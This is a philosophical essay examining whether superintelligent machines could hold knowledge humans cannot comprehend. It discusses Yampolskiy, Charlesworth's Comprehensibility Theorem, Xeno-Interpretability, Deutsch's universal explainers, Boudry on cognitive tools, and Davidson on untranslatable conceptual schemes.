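Yampolskiy also proposes a barrier based on intelligence tests. More demanding university courses require higher scores. Prospective students of the mathematical sciences, for example, average 163 on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, while prospective history students average 148. He infers that understanding a concept takes a minimum level of intelligence. Since nobody has scored 250 on an IQ test, nobody would be able to understand a concept that required more than that.

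This argument is weaker than the others because no theorem supports it. An IQ score mostly measures how someone compares with other people. On the usual scale, the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15, so a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average. Fewer than 1 in 10²³ people would reach it if scores followed a bell curve. No test could measure such a score, so nobody could have evidence that a particular concept requires it. Admissions scores show who tends to do well in a limited time, but a history student with a low score might still learn the mathematics with enough teaching.

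He compares us to a five-year-old who asks where babies come from and is told about a seed and an egg, but not about DNA. If machines understood as much more than adults as adults understand than small children, they might have to simplify everything for us. But the argument was supposed to establish whether the gap is that large.

### What an agent can prove about itself

According to Yampolskiy, an ideal explanation is a proof that a decision was correct. For example, a chess program might justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If explanations are proofs, the limits of proofs also apply to explanations, and Yampolskiy appeals to Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that proofs have limits. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that in any consistent system for arithmetic whose axioms a computer could list, some true statements cannot be proved. Yampolskiy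 concludes that some decisions are fundamentally unexplainable, though he admits that translating decisions into mathematical statements may not preserve their meaning.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem gives machines no advantage over people. A statement that cannot be proved from one set of axioms may follow from another, and people can adopt new axioms just as machines can. If a machine cannot prove the statement either, it has no explanation that people could fail to understand.

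Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a more relevant theorem, which he first published in 2006. It concerns halting problems, which involve determining whether a given program will ever stop. These can be very hard even for short programs. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stop if it finds one, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to show that this program will never stop.

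The theorem is about an agent, A, and a program, S. The agent can be a person, a team, a computer or a combination, and it may make mistakes about other things. The program tries to solve halting problems, but it may answer wrongly or never answer. A must give its proofs in a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves no false arithmetical statements. Suppose that A can do all of the following:

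1. For every program P, prove whether or not S gives a wrong answer about P.
2. For every program P, prove what S's answer about P is, whenever the system contains such a proof.
3. Prove that whatever S outputs is always an attempt to answer the halting problem it was given.
4. Draw simple consequences from these results and from some basic facts about programs, using up to three steps of the form "if p then q; p; so q".

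The Comprehensibility Theorem states that A can then find a halting problem, prove the correct answer to it, and prove that S does not answer it correctly.

The idea behind the proof resembles asking Alice, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" If she says "yes", she is wrong, because she did not answer "no". If she says "no", she is wrong, because she has just answered "no". If she stays silent, the correct answer is "no", but only somebody else can give it.

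Given S, one can write a program S′ that runs S on the question of whether S′ halts, and then does the opposite of what S answers. S′ runs forever if S answers "halts", stops if S answers "does not halt", and waits forever if S never answers. So S cannot answer correctly about S′, but A can. By assumption, A can prove whether S answers wrongly. If S does, A can prove which answer S gave, and the opposite is true. If S does not, it must give no answer, since any answer would be wrong, and so S′ never halts.

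Let S be a perfect simulation of A. S solves every halting problem that A solves, so A cannot prove that it solves one that S does not. Therefore no agent, human or artificial, can prove everything on the list about a program that exactly simulates it. Charlesworth writes that the theorem appears to restrict only what an agent can deduce about itself.

The same reasoning applies to any program that correctly answers every halting problem A can solve, including one that solves many more. People might still be able to comprehend such a superior machine, because the list requires A to succeed with every possible program, and the proof uses only what A can deduce about S′. They might fail with that one peculiar program and succeed with all the others. The theorem also does not prevent them from checking and understanding the machine's results, such as a proof that some program never halts. The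 machine could not do everything on the list for a simulation of itself, so it would have the same limitation.

Extending this result from proofs to understanding requires a further assumption. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that people do not really understand something until they have taught it to a computer. Charlesworth turns this into "Knuth's Thesis", that fully understanding something in the physical world requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. If the thesis is true, no agent can fully understand itself. If no program can accurately simulate the agent, the thesis rules out full understanding directly, and if one can, the theorem rules it out. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is true. It sets a much higher standard than ordinary understanding, since a car mechanic can understand an engine without being able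 to prove anything about a simulation of it.

An advantage of Charlesworth's theorem over older attempts to apply Gödel's result to human minds is that it can apply to people who make mistakes, because the agent needs to be right only about S. The older attempts assumed that people reason with perfect consistency, because in standard logic a single contradiction makes everything provable.

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, describes another theorem, which does not require the agent to prove anything. If a program can accurately simulate an agent's answers, there is a specific halting problem that the agent cannot answer correctly, and one can construct that problem given the simulation. He applies this to groups as well as individuals, and concludes that a group of people could not fully master software that simulated them. He remarks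 that it might not be surprising if they also failed to understand an AI superior to them, but the theorem is about software that simulates the group.

This argument comes closer than the others to identifying a truth that an agent cannot reach. But the agent can understand the question, which is only whether a certain program stops. The theorem also assumes that the agent gets no outside help. An outsider could work out the answer and tell the agent afterwards, just as Alice's friends could tell her the right answer. If the agent were all of humanity, a machine might be able to do the same for us.

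Charlesworth points out that Gödel's theorem also seemed narrow at first. Many mathematicians thought it concerned only odd statements about logical systems themselves, until logicians found ordinary mathematical questions that the standard axioms could not settle. Similar discoveries might extend Charlesworth's results, but this would require new theorems.

### More properties than descriptions

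The arguments so far compare the abilities of minds and machines. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) instead compares the number of distinctions that could exist inside a machine with the number that anyone could describe. It suggests that large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept.

At any point in its computation, a network has an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. Pierucci and colleagues count any set of these states as a property. A property might be the set of all states in which the network is representing Paris, or an arbitrary set of states with nothing in common.

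1. Scientists communicate in finite descriptions, which may use words, equations or computer code.
2. Finite descriptions are countable, meaning that one could put them all in a single endless list, for example with the shortest first.
3. If a network has infinitely many possible states, its properties are uncountable, so no list could include them all.
4. So some properties have no finite description.

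Step 3 follows from a theorem by the mathematician Georg Cantor. Given any list of properties and an endless sequence of different states, we can define a new property that the first state has exactly when it lacks the first property on the list, the second state has exactly when it lacks the second property, and so on. The new property differs from each listed property for at least one state, so the list is incomplete.

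Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so they have finitely many states. If a property is treated as the set of states that have it, N states give 2ᴺ properties, because each state is in or out of the set. Three states, for example, give eight properties: one that no state has, three that only one state has, three that exactly two states have, and one that all three have. Each property has a finite description, since one can list the states that have it.

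The list would be impractically long. Even ten 16-bit numbers have 2¹⁶⁰ possible states, or about 10⁴⁸. Recording whether each state has a given property would take about 10⁴⁸ bits, and by the counting argument about compression, almost no properties have a much shorter description. Pierucci and colleagues therefore treat the gap in real networks as one of complexity.

This gives the machine no advantage over people, because its own finite descriptions are countable too. A trained network is a finite string of code and weights. If it uses some property in its computations, that string, with a note of what to look for, describes the property. So no such network could use a property that has no finite description. The same argument applies to properties with very long descriptions. A network that takes up a trillion bits cannot compute a property whose shortest description has 10⁴⁸ bits, because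 the network would itself provide a much shorter description.

People may not be able to understand every property that a network uses, even if it can be described. A trillion bits of code would describe a property, but nobody would learn from them what it meant. Pierucci and colleagues similarly say that researchers might locate something in a model, measure when it is active and change its effects without being able to interpret it. This gap between describing a property and understanding it is separate from the counting argument, which is about properties that have no manageable description.

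Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the count establishes little, since most of the properties it covers are arbitrary divisions or noise. They call something a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a part in the network's computation. For instance, a point exists exactly halfway between a model's state for love and its state for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but they find it interesting only if the model uses it. They treat it as an empirical question whether trained models use distinctions outside human concepts, and propose looking for stable internal structures that affect a model's behaviour but resist interpretation.

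They expect a good deal of overlap with human concepts, because language models learn mostly from human writing. They also point out that nothing in a network's design confines it to distinctions people already make. However, they define human concepts as those available to human interpreters, so people might still be able to learn a distinction that falls outside that set.

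## The case that people can understand anything that can be explained

Many critics of the idea that human understanding has a limit say only that nobody has shown there is one. Deutsch goes much further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people can understand anything that can be explained, so no extraterrestrial or machine could have an explanation that people could never understand. Boudry and colleagues reach a similar but more cautious conclusion from the tools that people have used to extend their minds.

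### What makes a computer universal

Deutsch's argument starts from the fact that what a computer does depends on the program in its memory. A phone can therefore add, play chess and edit photographs without any change to its parts, whereas an adding machine can only add.

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a very simple machine could be this flexible. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, following a table of rules such as "in state 3, if the square contains a 1, write a 0, move one square left and go to state 5". Machines with different tables do different jobs, but Turing found a table for a universal machine, which can do the job of any other once that machine's table is written on its tape. The universal machine keeps track of which state the other machine would be in and which symbol it would be reading, finds the rule for that case, carries it out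 and repeats the process. It is slower than the machine it imitates, but it needs no new operations, because the other machine's rules are stored as symbols on the tape.

Given enough time, a person with a pencil and enough paper can compute anything that a computer can. For example, someone who had never learned to play chess could work out a chess program's next move by following its code by hand. Even quantum computers, which Deutsch helped to invent, cannot compute anything that a Turing machine could not, though they should be much faster at some calculations.

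In Naval's interview *Deutsch Files II*, Deutsch also describes computation as "physically universal", meaning that a computer can mimic any physical object. Unlike Turing's result, this claim depends on the laws of physics. If it is true, a computer could mimic a brain, and whatever brains do when they understand something is a computation that other hardware could perform.

### Deutsch's dilemma

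Deutsch uses universality to answer Rees's suggestion that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes this passage from his book.

1. Suppose that some other being could understand something that people could not.
2. Then people must lack either speed and memory or something else.
3. If they lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries.
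4. If they lack something that no amount of computing could supply, then part of the world is not explicable.
5. To say that part of the world is not explicable is to appeal to the supernatural.
6. So there is no good reason to believe in such a being.

Step 4 is hard to accept as it stands. McGinn may be wrong, but he thinks that consciousness has a perfectly natural explanation, which another kind of mind might find easy. Deutsch answers that anyone who accepts a realm that only superhumans could understand might as well have kept the myth of Persephone, in which winter comes because a goddess has to spend part of each year in the underworld. This is good advice for scientists, who would never have explained the seasons if they had assumed they couldn't, but it doesn't show that people can understand every explanation.

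Deutsch gives a better argument for step 4 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*. Suppose extraterrestrials have a special part of the brain that lets them grasp concepts we cannot. That part must receive signals from the rest of the brain and send signals back. An artificial device could compute which signals to send, and it would do the same job if surgeons connected it to a human brain. Deutsch's own example is a person born without the part of the brain needed for love, who could feel love after receiving such a device. So people could acquire anything that specialized hardware gives to other beings.

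If brains work by computation, this seems right, but it proves less than Deutsch needs. He also told Patel that someone could in principle give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. Nobody would conclude from this that apes can understand quantum mechanics. Likewise, we can't conclude that we can understand something as we are just because surgeons could turn us into beings who understood it.

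Deutsch would answer that people do not need such changes. In his view, apes differ from people mainly in their software, because they lack the program that people already use to create explanations. His case therefore depends on the human program being universal, which Turing's result about hardware does not establish.

Deutsch's reason for believing this is that universality tends to arrive all at once, as it did in number systems. A system that needs a new symbol for each larger size of number, as Roman numerals do, soon runs out of symbols. A small change in the rules removes this limit: if the value of a digit depends on its position, people can write any whole number with just ten digits. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain similarly arrived in a single jump during human evolution, along with attributes such as consciousness. He calls this a tentative assumption and admits that there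 is little explanation of any of these attributes.

The comparison with numerals also suggests a difficulty, because digits can express every whole number, but no finite string of them gives the exact value of √2. A system can be universal for one kind of thing and still leave out another. To know that people are universal explainers, one would need to know that human explanations cover everything that can be explained, and not just an infinite part of it.

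When Patel asked Deutsch what could show that he was wrong, Deutsch replied that no experiment could, because his theory is philosophical. But he said that claims of insolubility are bad explanations, because anyone can say that a problem is beyond us, just as anyone can say that a robot has secretly replaced Patel for the next few minutes. Such a claim is worth taking seriously only if it explains why the problem is insoluble. Mathematicians have given such explanations, for example by proving that some propositions are undecidable. Even then, Deutsch argues, people could understand a law of physics that included an undecidable function, because they could write the function as f(x) and study its properties without being able to calculate its values.

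It is reasonable to expect anyone who claims that people cannot do something to explain why, but by the same standard Deutsch should explain how people can understand everything explicable. He has no such explanation, since nobody knows what program lets people create explanations.

### Machines as universal explainers

Deutsch extends his theory to machines. In 2011 he guessed that every AI is a person, "a general-purpose explainer". By an AI he meant a machine that could think about anything, which excluded chatbots that merely became better at imitating people. If he is right, a thinking machine would differ from us only in degree, such as in speed and memory. It would also share our limits. For example, it could not solve every halting problem, because no computer can.

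Deutsch has since accepted a test for such a machine. At an event on 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to him that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*. Physicists have been trying for about a century to reconcile gravity with quantum theory. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find it convincing evidence of general intelligence if a future model solved the problem and could explain why it had chosen it and how it had solved it.

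A machine could pass this test only if people could follow its explanation. If it solved quantum gravity and physicists could confirm its predictions but not understand its account, they could not tell from the test why they didn't understand it. Deutsch could say that the machine was not an explainer, or that its explanation was poor. Someone who believed in a ceiling on human understanding could say that the machine had gone beyond it.

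### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn Deutsch's idea into a conjecture about neural networks, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They think a network that has learned regularities in the world implicitly contains explanations, even if nobody has extracted them. According to the strong version of the principle, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of such an intelligence if it belongs to some "explanatory complexity class". The weak version limits this claim to most of its important behaviour. People may take as long as they need and use memory devices, other cognitive tools and good, concise explanations.

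The idea of a class comes from computing, where universal Turing machines can all imitate one another. Perhaps all the intelligences in some class can likewise understand one another. But nobody has yet defined these classes, which makes the principle difficult to assess. It would be true by definition if the class contained only the intelligences that people can understand, and at least as bold as Deutsch's theory if the class contained every possible intelligence.

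Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they give no arguments that the principle is true. They ask mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers to make it precise and then try to prove it. Their interest is partly practical, because researchers who study the inner workings of networks could not get far if most of what they found were incomprehensible. Those researchers therefore have a reason to hope that the weak version is true, but this is not evidence for it.

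They add that if the principle is true, any machine knowledge can become human knowledge. This seems to follow only from the strong version. Suppose a network answers a million questions and people can understand how it reached all but 10,000 of the answers. The weak version might then be true of the network, but those 10,000 answers could include its most important discoveries.

### Tools that extend the mind

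Boudry and colleagues begin with the senses. Nobody can see X-rays or hear ultrasound, but scientists detect both with instruments that turn them into something people can see or hear. Whether people are "closed" to X-rays depends on whether instruments count. Boudry and colleagues think pessimists about human understanding tend to ask only what unaided brains can understand, when they should ask what brains can understand with all the aids people have invented or might invent.

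These aids include writing, which stores far more than anyone can remember, and mathematics, which lets people reason about things they cannot picture. They also include other people. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues argue that the scientific community does. Dennett calls this shared understanding "distributed comprehension".

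A community understands something when its members can jointly explain it and apply it to new cases. Dividing up the work does not always achieve this. A thousand mathematicians could each check a million steps of a billion-step proof without any of them being able to say why the theorem is true. The physicists are in a better position, because each specialist can explain her part to the others, and some of them understand how the parts fit together.

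Boudry and colleagues think the most important feature of these tools is that people can combine them without any fixed limit. Ten tools give 1,023 possible combinations and twenty give more than a million, and people use the tools they have to make new ones. So nobody can list in advance everything that people might come to understand. They suggest that other animals may be limited like an adding machine, while human thought may be extensible like a universal computer. This is close to Deutsch's view, but they present it only as a possibility.

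Boudry and colleagues think that tools can extend imaginative understanding as well as representational access, because people can build one analogy on another. Newton explained how a planet orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop so fast that it never lands. Once the solar system was familiar, Ernest Rutherford could use it as a model of the atom, with electrons circling a nucleus. Physics students still learn this model and why it fails, then a better model, and then quantum theory, and each stage gives them enough intuition to reach the next.

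Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that science is already meeting the limits of brains that evolved for reproduction. Its evidence is quantum theory, which it says physicists accepted because it works and not because it makes sense. Deutsch thinks the theory makes perfect sense on the "many worlds" interpretation, in which a particle follows every path open to it, each in a different universe. The article objects that very few other physicists find this interpretation compelling, and so questions whether it is really an explanation.

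Popularity is a poor test of an explanation, because Newton's explanation of the planets was just as good before anyone else had read it. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* also reports Deutsch's reply to complaints that modern physics is unintuitive, which is that people know space-time is curved and the earth is round even though neither feels that way. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that knowledge has to feel natural. It is less convincing for quantum theory, because physicists who can use the equations expertly still disagree about what they describe. Their disagreement could be a sign of a limit on human understanding, or they may one day settle it.

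Even if tools have no fixed limit, progress may keep slowing. Boudry and colleagues expect that if there is a limit to human knowledge, reaching it will be like sinking into a swamp rather than hitting a wall. Each advance would take more effort than the last, but none would be impossible. They accept that eventually only a few people, or none, might be able to comprehend some theories. A machine might make the same advances much faster. In that case, no particular discovery would be beyond human reach, but people might never catch up.

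### Whether the burden of proof is fair

Boudry demands that anyone who declares a problem closed to human minds rule out every combination of tools and collaborators, including tools that do not exist yet. This seems impossible, since nobody knows what tools people will invent.

Mathematicians have met similar demands, however. The geometers of ancient Greece wanted to divide any angle into three equal parts using only a straightedge and a compass. One can combine these tools in endlessly many ways, and people looked for one that worked for about two thousand years. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that there isn't one. Starting from a length of 1, the two tools can produce only lengths that one can calculate by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Trisecting an angle of 60° would produce a length x for which

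8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

and no length of that kind solves this equation. So an endless supply of combinations can still leave something out, and someone who understands the tools well enough can prove it.

But Wantzel's proof covers only those two tools. A ruler with two marks on it is enough to trisect any angle, by a method attributed to Archimedes. Someone who had concluded from the proof that people could never trisect angles would have been wrong, because people could add a tool. McGinn says that consciousness is a mystery that human intelligence "will never unravel", so it is fair to expect him to rule out new tools as well as new combinations of old ones. His rough sketch of how people form concepts does not do this.

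Deutsch's claim that people can understand anything that can be explained is as sweeping about future inquiry as McGinn's, and Deutsch has just as much to prove. Failing to prove that a problem is insoluble gives little reason to think that people will solve it. Boudry and colleagues avoid this burden by claiming only that pessimism is premature, and they write that it would be hubris to assume that people will fully comprehend every theory. It would also be unfair to place the burden on someone who says only that there may be truths people cannot understand.

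### Computing something and explaining it

The most common objection to Deutsch is that a universal computer need not be a universal explainer. A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* gives the example of the Ackermann function, which turns two whole numbers into a third. If the second number is n, the result is n + 2 when the first number is 1, 2n + 3 when it is 2, and 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3 when it is 3. Each step repeats the operation before it, so addition becomes multiplication, then powers, then towers of powers. The result for 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits. The commenter says that with an infinite notebook and unlimited time he could probably calculate the result for 5 and 5, but that this has little to do with understanding it.

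Someone could follow the rule for centuries without noticing why the numbers grow so fast, or could understand why from the paragraph above without calculating any of them.

Another commenter defends Deutsch by noting that he treats universality in computing and universality in explaining as different things. This is fair to Deutsch, but it means he needs separate evidence that people are universal explainers. The physical argument provides some. If understanding is a computation, then human hardware with enough added memory could run the program that a machine runs when it understands something. It is unclear how the person would get that program, and whether she would be the one who understood.

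A universal computer, such as a phone, can run millions of programs that nobody has written yet, but somebody has to write them first. A universal explainer, as Deutsch describes it, has to create its explanations itself. So a brain might have all the hardware it needed to understand something and never arrive at the right program.

Patel suggested that cats may have a limited kind of creativity, and that people's creativity might be limited too. He described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen another cat do this. The cat seems to have formed a theory and tested it. Deutsch replied that animals do not create explanations at all. He said the cat's genes contain sophisticated programs for dealing with new surroundings, and another animal with the same program would do the same thing. A dog caught in a bush, he said, can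 only shake itself, because it has no program for making things temporarily worse in order to get out.

Human creativity could have limits even if Deutsch is right about cats and dogs. A mind might be able to create some explanations but never others. Deutsch thinks creativity is either absent or universal, but this again assumes a single jump, which the behaviour of animals cannot confirm.

The objection about creating programs matters less when a machine has already found the explanation, because people would then only have to learn it, as most readers do with the Gaussian-integer proof. The important question is then what people can learn when taught. A commenter in the forum discussion observes that people cannot wipe and reload their brains as they can a computer's memory, so some built-in feature might stop them from installing a program that their hardware could run.

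### Why people learn such different amounts

People differ widely in what they learn, which is surprising if everyone is a universal explainer. Patel asked whether someone he called the village idiot could create the theory of quantum computing. He said 21 to 24 per cent of Americans had scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and took this to mean they could not do things like find the expiry date on a driving licence.

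Deutsch agreed that brain damage can prevent learning, but he thought that a problem affecting so many people must lie in their software. He compared them to the writer Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, though nothing about his brain stops him. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and quickly learned languages they had never wanted or expected to speak. Deutsch thought that people who cannot read a licence belong, in effect, to a different culture. They could learn quantum computing, but they would first have to learn much else, including habits of reasoning that educated people take for granted.

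Patel then pointed to identical twins who grow up in different families. He said the correlation between their IQ scores is 0.8, about as high as for one person who takes the test on two different days. Deutsch suggested that some unknown factor might explain this. For example, IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and something about the twins might lead both families to treat them alike without realizing it. Patel found it odd that parents would respond so reliably to a trait that no researcher had identified.

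Patel has the better argument here. An unidentified factor is a bad explanation by Deutsch's own standard, because it could explain away almost any result. But Deutsch does not need this explanation. Even if genes explain why twins' scores are alike, genes might affect how quickly people learn without limiting what they can eventually understand. Deutsch accepts that software can be partly genetic and still be changeable.

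A more serious problem is that his theory fits any result. If someone learns quantum computing, the theory says she was able to, and if she doesn't, it says she lacked enough motivation or the right background. A fair test would need people who were highly motivated, had excellent teachers and spent many years on a subject without understanding it. Even they would show only that some people cannot learn some things. People could still understand everything that can be explained, in the sense that for each explanation there is somebody who could understand it. But differences in ability make a limit on human understanding easier to imagine, as Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds does.

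### A trillion steps

In principle, a person could trace every operation in a machine's reasoning. If the machine reached a conclusion in a trillion operations, and the person traced one every second without stopping, it would take about 31,700 years, or nearly 400 lifetimes of 80 years. A modern graphics chip can do a trillion operations in less than a second.

She might share the work. If the steps did not depend on one another, a million people could trace them all in under 12 days, though each would see only a millionth of the reasoning. If each step depended on the one before, the readers would have to work in turn, and adding people would not save time. The last reader would know little about the reasoning beyond what was in the notes from hundreds of predecessors.

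Deutsch told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. He also accepts that the universe may contain only finite computing power. But he regards these as limits of speed and memory, which apply to every mind, rather than limits on what people can comprehend.

He is right that the difference matters, because no amount of paper or time would help a dog understand prime numbers. But being able to understand an explanation in principle is little help to a person who has to decide this year whether to trust a machine. If the explanation takes 400 lifetimes to read, then for her purposes nobody understands it.

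However, a long calculation may have a short explanation. There are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips through 30 cities, so finding the shortest by checking every one would take about 140 billion years at a trillion a second. But programs can take only a few seconds to find the shortest route and prove that it is the shortest, because their methods rule out huge numbers of routes at once. People can understand why those methods work. So the number of steps a machine took does not determine how long a person would need to understand its conclusion. Deutsch's case is strongest if good explanations tend to be short, but neither computational universality nor the history of tools guarantees that they are.

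### Whether the tool or its user understands

Deutsch's other answer to the problem of time is that people can use any computer that thinks faster than the brain to speed up their own thinking. In his book he quotes Einstein's remark that "My pencil and I are more clever than I."

A commenter in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* replies that pencils help Einstein in a rather special way. Einstein writes things down to avoid forgetting them or making mistakes, but the important points go back into his head, where he can reason with them further. Other tools do the work without putting anything back in the user's head. The commenter imagines learning, at age five, the symbol manipulations of Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not" on which computers depend. The child could then carry out any computation, including one about how semiconductors behave. But he would not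 know why he was doing it or how it related to anything else, and if he forgot a step he could not work it out again.

In a similar example from the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a book of instructions. His answers are perfect, but he does not understand a word of them. One reply is that the man, the book and the room together understand Chinese. Even if that is true, the man himself still does not understand it. In the same way, a person and a machine might together understand a theory that the person did not understand at all.

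Whether a tool gives its user understanding depends on what she can do with the results. A climate scientist does not do the arithmetic in her computer model, and many of its steps are hidden from her, a condition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. But she can double the carbon dioxide, hold the clouds fixed and run the model again. After many such experiments, she may be able to explain why the Arctic warms faster than the tropics and predict what a new change would do. The experiments help her understand the climate in a way that a single forecast of the temperature in 2100 would not.

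This makes the third step of Deutsch's dilemma less secure than it looks. Computers can supply the speed and memory to carry out a calculation, but they give a person understanding only if they can also reduce it to something that fits in the person's head, and some calculations may not reduce that far. Deutsch could reply that engineers might add capacity to the brain. The commenter accepts that if someone added hardware to his brain very slowly, so that his thoughts ran seamlessly across the old and new parts, he would come to regard the additions as part of his mind. He thinks this future self could understand anything.

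The claim that people can understand everything that can be explained would then be true of people very unlike us. Deutsch may not mind, since he would call a thinking machine a person too. In his sense, people would understand a theory even if only machines understood it. This would be little comfort to someone worried about living among discoveries she can't understand. The commenter doubts that his enlarged self could explain what it knew to his present self, any more than he could have explained semiconductors to himself in kindergarten.

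## The limits argument: whether a machine could tell us what we cannot comprehend

The commenter who doubted that his enlarged self could explain anything to his present self reasoned that a speaker can pass on only what the hearer can understand. The limits argument applies the same principle to machines.

1. To relay something to a person, a machine has to put it into a form that she can represent.
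2. Whatever she can represent lies within her representational capacity, which covers everything she could ever come to represent.
3. So a machine cannot relay to her anything that lies outside that capacity.

Step 2 is little more than a definition, and the argument can seem obvious, but it is easy to confuse two very different conclusions. The modest one is that if a machine had knowledge outside our capacity, we could not acquire it. The strong one is that no such knowledge exists, or that talk of it is meaningless.

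### What the strong conclusion needs

The strong conclusion also requires the premise that whatever a machine cannot relay to people either does not exist or makes no sense to discuss. The same premise about dogs is false, because nobody can relay to a dog that 7 is prime, yet 7 is prime and people can discuss prime numbers sensibly. Anyone who accepts the strong conclusion has to explain why the premise would hold for people when it fails for dogs.

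Luckham defends the modest conclusion in *A Future Artificial Intelligence May Attain Concepts Unknown To Mankind*. He holds that people derive all their concepts from their experience of life on earth. They begin with ideas such as distance, mass and time, and use these to define others, such as a black hole. He thinks an AI would probably not be limited this way, since it would have access to our telescopes, particle detectors and space probes. It might form concepts outside any experience people can have, and it could never explain those to us. We would see it do strange things but could never be certain that they came from a better understanding of the universe.

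His reason for expecting AI to differ from us is weak. Astronomers use the same telescopes, so if instruments can take a machine beyond earthly experience, they can presumably take people there too. But the modest conclusion does not depend on how the machine got its concepts, or on whether any machine will ever have a concept that people could not acquire.

People often argue that something must lie outside our capacity because brains are finite. Maitzen (2013), answering a reader's question on the website AskPhilosophers, asks why a brain with a finite capacity for storage and calculation would not also have a finite capacity for understanding. He adds that nobody could completely understand even his car, because there are infinitely many facts about it, including its exact, unrounded mass. A finite machine could not store the exact value of that mass either.

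A finite capacity limits how much one person can understand in total, but it may not put any particular thing out of reach. A bookcase with room for a hundred books cannot hold a whole library, but it might hold any one of the library's books. To show that some things are beyond human understanding, one would have to know something about how much capacity each of them requires.

### Davidson on untranslatable thought

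The best-known argument for the strong conclusion is in Davidson's *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973). Davidson was writing about people, and he argued against the view that two groups may have such different systems of concepts, or "conceptual schemes", that neither could translate what the other said. He assumes that people with different schemes must speak languages they cannot translate into each other, and then asks whether we can make sense of a language that we could not translate at all.

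Suppose a machine prints page after page of symbols, and linguists work on them for decades without translating a line. Their failure may suggest that the machine is expressing thoughts too advanced for us, but it is equally good evidence that the symbols are not a language. Davidson thinks any evidence for the first conclusion would also be evidence for the second. He admits that simply declaring this would make translatability part of the definition of a language, so he looks for an argument.

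He begins by linking speech to belief. Someone who sincerely asserts that perseverance keeps honour bright must believe that it does, and must intend to present herself as believing it. We could hardly credit her with such a specific belief unless we could translate her words. Similarly, the linguists would have no grounds for crediting the machine with any particular thought.

Davidson questions whether an interpreter could show us that there is a language we cannot translate. He imagines that we can translate Saturnian into English and that speakers of Saturnian can translate Plutonian, but that nobody can translate Plutonian into English. If the Saturnians told us they were translating Plutonian, we would have only our own translation of what they said, and we might start to wonder whether it was right. The same doubt would arise if we relied on one AI to tell us that a more advanced one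 was thinking.

His main argument concerns truth. If an alien scheme is to count as a way of describing the world, it must fit the evidence, and he argues that to fit all possible evidence is simply to be true. A scheme different from ours would therefore have to be "largely true but not translatable". He then appeals to the logician Alfred Tarski, who held that an adequate theory of truth for a language must imply, for each sentence, a statement like this one:

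"Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half translates the German sentence into English. Davidson concludes that we do not understand truth, as applied to a language, apart from translation into a language we know. So we cannot really understand the suggestion that some sentences are true but untranslatable.

This last step is doubtful. Nobody can read Linear A, a script from Bronze Age Crete, but we can suppose that some of its inscriptions are true. Davidson could reply that someone may yet translate them, but we seem to understand the supposition whether or not anyone ever could. Tarski's condition specifies only what a theory of truth should imply about sentences we can translate, and the claim that truth means nothing for other sentences goes beyond it.

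Davidson also considers languages that we can translate only in part. Suppose a friend with good eyesight sees a ketch, a two-masted boat, and calls it a "yawl". You will probably decide that she uses the word differently from you. You can decide this only because you already agree with her about boats, masts and the sea. Davidson argues that to interpret anyone, we must assume that they are right about most things, so we could never be in a position to judge that their concepts or beliefs were radically different from ours. He does not infer that everyone shares a single conceptual scheme, because he thinks that idea is just as hard to make sense of as the idea of different schemes. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) objects that he equivocates in moving from the claim that there are no untranslatable languages to the claim that there are no alternative schemes.

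Even if Davidson is right, a machine could have a few concepts that we lack. He accepts that one language may have a word with no equivalent in another, and that we can make sense of such gaps when they are small enough. A machine that outstripped us would probably differ from us in this limited way. It could discuss trains and the weather in ordinary English and also use perhaps a dozen terms that nobody had managed to translate. Because it talked sensibly about everything else, we would have some reason to think those terms meant something.

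### Nagel's reply and the child at the chessboard

Nagel's people with a permanent mental age of nine are also a problem for Davidson. Suppose one of them hears adults discussing Gödel's theorem and cannot put what they are saying into any words she understands. If she followed Davidson's reasoning, she might wrongly conclude that they were not expressing truths at all. The adults can translate everything she says, but she cannot do the same for them. Davidson mentions the possibility of such asymmetries but sets it aside, yet we may be in her position with a very capable machine.

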